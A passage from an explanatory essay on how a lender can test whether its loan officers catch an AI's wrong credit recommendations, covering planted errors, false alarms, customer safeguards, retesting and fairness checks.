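The lender also has to measure false alarms, for instance by having a second officer review a sample of overrides. An AI that is 95% accurate makes 50 mistakes per 1,000 files. An officer who catches 75% of those mistakes but wrongly overrides 15% of the correct recommendations would raise the total to 155.

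### Which errors to insert

The inserted errors should resemble the AI's real ones, including the ones that are hard to see. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in ways that didn't show. Those who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, or saw evidence of it and misread it. A lender that inserted only obvious errors would overestimate how well its officers catch mistakes, and it couldn't correct for this by asking them how sure they were.

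The direction of the error matters too. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work wrongly marked 5 out of 10. The work deserved either 8 or 2, and teachers could work out the fair mark because the researchers had labelled each answer correct or incorrect. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and others that an AI had.

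When the mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks ended up 22% further from the fair mark if they thought the AI had given it. This belief made no significant difference when the mark was too generous. Each teacher marked only one exercise in an online survey, so teachers may take more care with their own students. Still, a wrong refusal by a lender is comparable to a harsh mark, and the lender is less likely to discover it unaided than any other mistake. The lender should therefore insert both wrong refusals and wrong approvals, and report the catch rate for each separately.

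### Protecting customers and officers

An inserted error must never harm a customer. The safest method is to invent an application, or to reuse a closed one with the personal details removed. The software labels the application as a test, hides the label from officers, and blocks any letter, payment or credit search that would follow. The lender should test the block before relying on it. Changing the AI's recommendation on a live application is riskier, because a real person gets the wrong decision if the officer misses the change and the block fails.

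The lender should tell officers that it inserts errors, but not when or where. Secret tests would damage trust once somebody found out. Officers who know about the tests may become more careful, which is good if it lasts. The lender can check whether officers treat the test files differently by comparing how long they spend on those files and on ordinary ones. If they have learned to recognise the test files, the catch rate is a poor measure of their normal work.

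Bonuses for catching errors would encourage officers to override the AI more often, which would cause more false alarms. It would be better to show each officer the correct answer soon after her decision. This gives her feedback that lending rarely provides and tells her that the AI's error was planted. The physicians in Schlicker's study got no such feedback, and as the AI got worse, they lost confidence in their own diagnoses faster than they lost trust in the AI.

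### When to test again

A lender can't rely on its officers to report that the AI has changed. In Schlicker's experiment, only 6 of the 48 physicians said afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes. The lender therefore needs someone to track the AI's accuracy across many files. Gaube and colleagues treat this tracking as a separate layer of oversight.

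Langer, Lazar and Baum leave open how often an organisation should repeat its tests. It could sensibly repeat the full comparison whenever the supplier changes the model, and insert errors continuously. Reviewing sixty inserted files takes the officers about ten hours a quarter. The organisation would have reason to insert more if the workload rose sharply, a group of new officers joined or the economy changed.

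They also suggest that an organisation could save money by starting with a checklist and running an empirical test only if the checklist doesn't give a clear result. But the lender could truthfully tick every item while its officers missed most errors. It would be safer to run a small test every time and use the checklist to decide where to look more closely.

### Fairness and dignity

A test needs right answers, and fairness may not have any that everyone accepts. Langer, Lazar and Baum note that fairness has several definitions and that an AI can't satisfy them all at once. For example, the lender might want every district to have the same approval rate, or the same share of good customers wrongly refused. If repayment rates differ between districts, achieving one may rule out the other, so the directors have to choose a definition before anyone can count violations.

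Even then, an officer may be unable to catch the error. Suppose the lender creates two applications that are identical except for the district, and the AI approves one and refuses the other. An officer who sees only the refusal can't know about the approval, so the lender should run such pairs through the AI directly and have an analyst compare outcomes across districts. It should test individual officers only on errors that are visible in a single file.

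The lender may also want a person to review refusals out of respect for applicants, even if this makes decisions less accurate. It should then record how many mistakes the review adds, which in the earlier example is 30 per 1,000 applications compared with the AI alone. It can also test whether applicants get the respect the review is meant to show them. A colleague could pose as a refused applicant, ask for the reasons and send in a letter about a new job. If she gets a standard reply and nobody reads the letter, the review isn't protecting applicants' dignity either.

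### Who has published such tests

The closest published examples come from public bodies. Dane County's courts let researchers randomise what judges saw in real hearings. At the European Commission, Gaudeul and colleagues tested professionals on simplified hiring and lending decisions, though not in their own jobs.

In an online experiment, Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2025), asked consumers to judge credit decisions with known errors, in which the algorithm had either used incorrect data or applied flawed logic. The FCA reported in *Credit where credit is due* that how well an explanation worked depended on the type of error. A lender that tested its loan officers only with misread payslips would therefore not learn whether they could spot a bad lending rule. Because the participants were consumers, the experiment doesn't show how trained loan officers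 would perform.

Companies publish much less. IMDA's case study of Dayos, for example, doesn't report how many errors the company's regular audits find. Companies may have run tests and kept the results private, since a refused customer's lawyer could use a low catch rate against them. A lender could publish its results in a short table showing the version of the AI, the date, the number of errors inserted, the share caught for refusals and for approvals, and the false-alarm rate.
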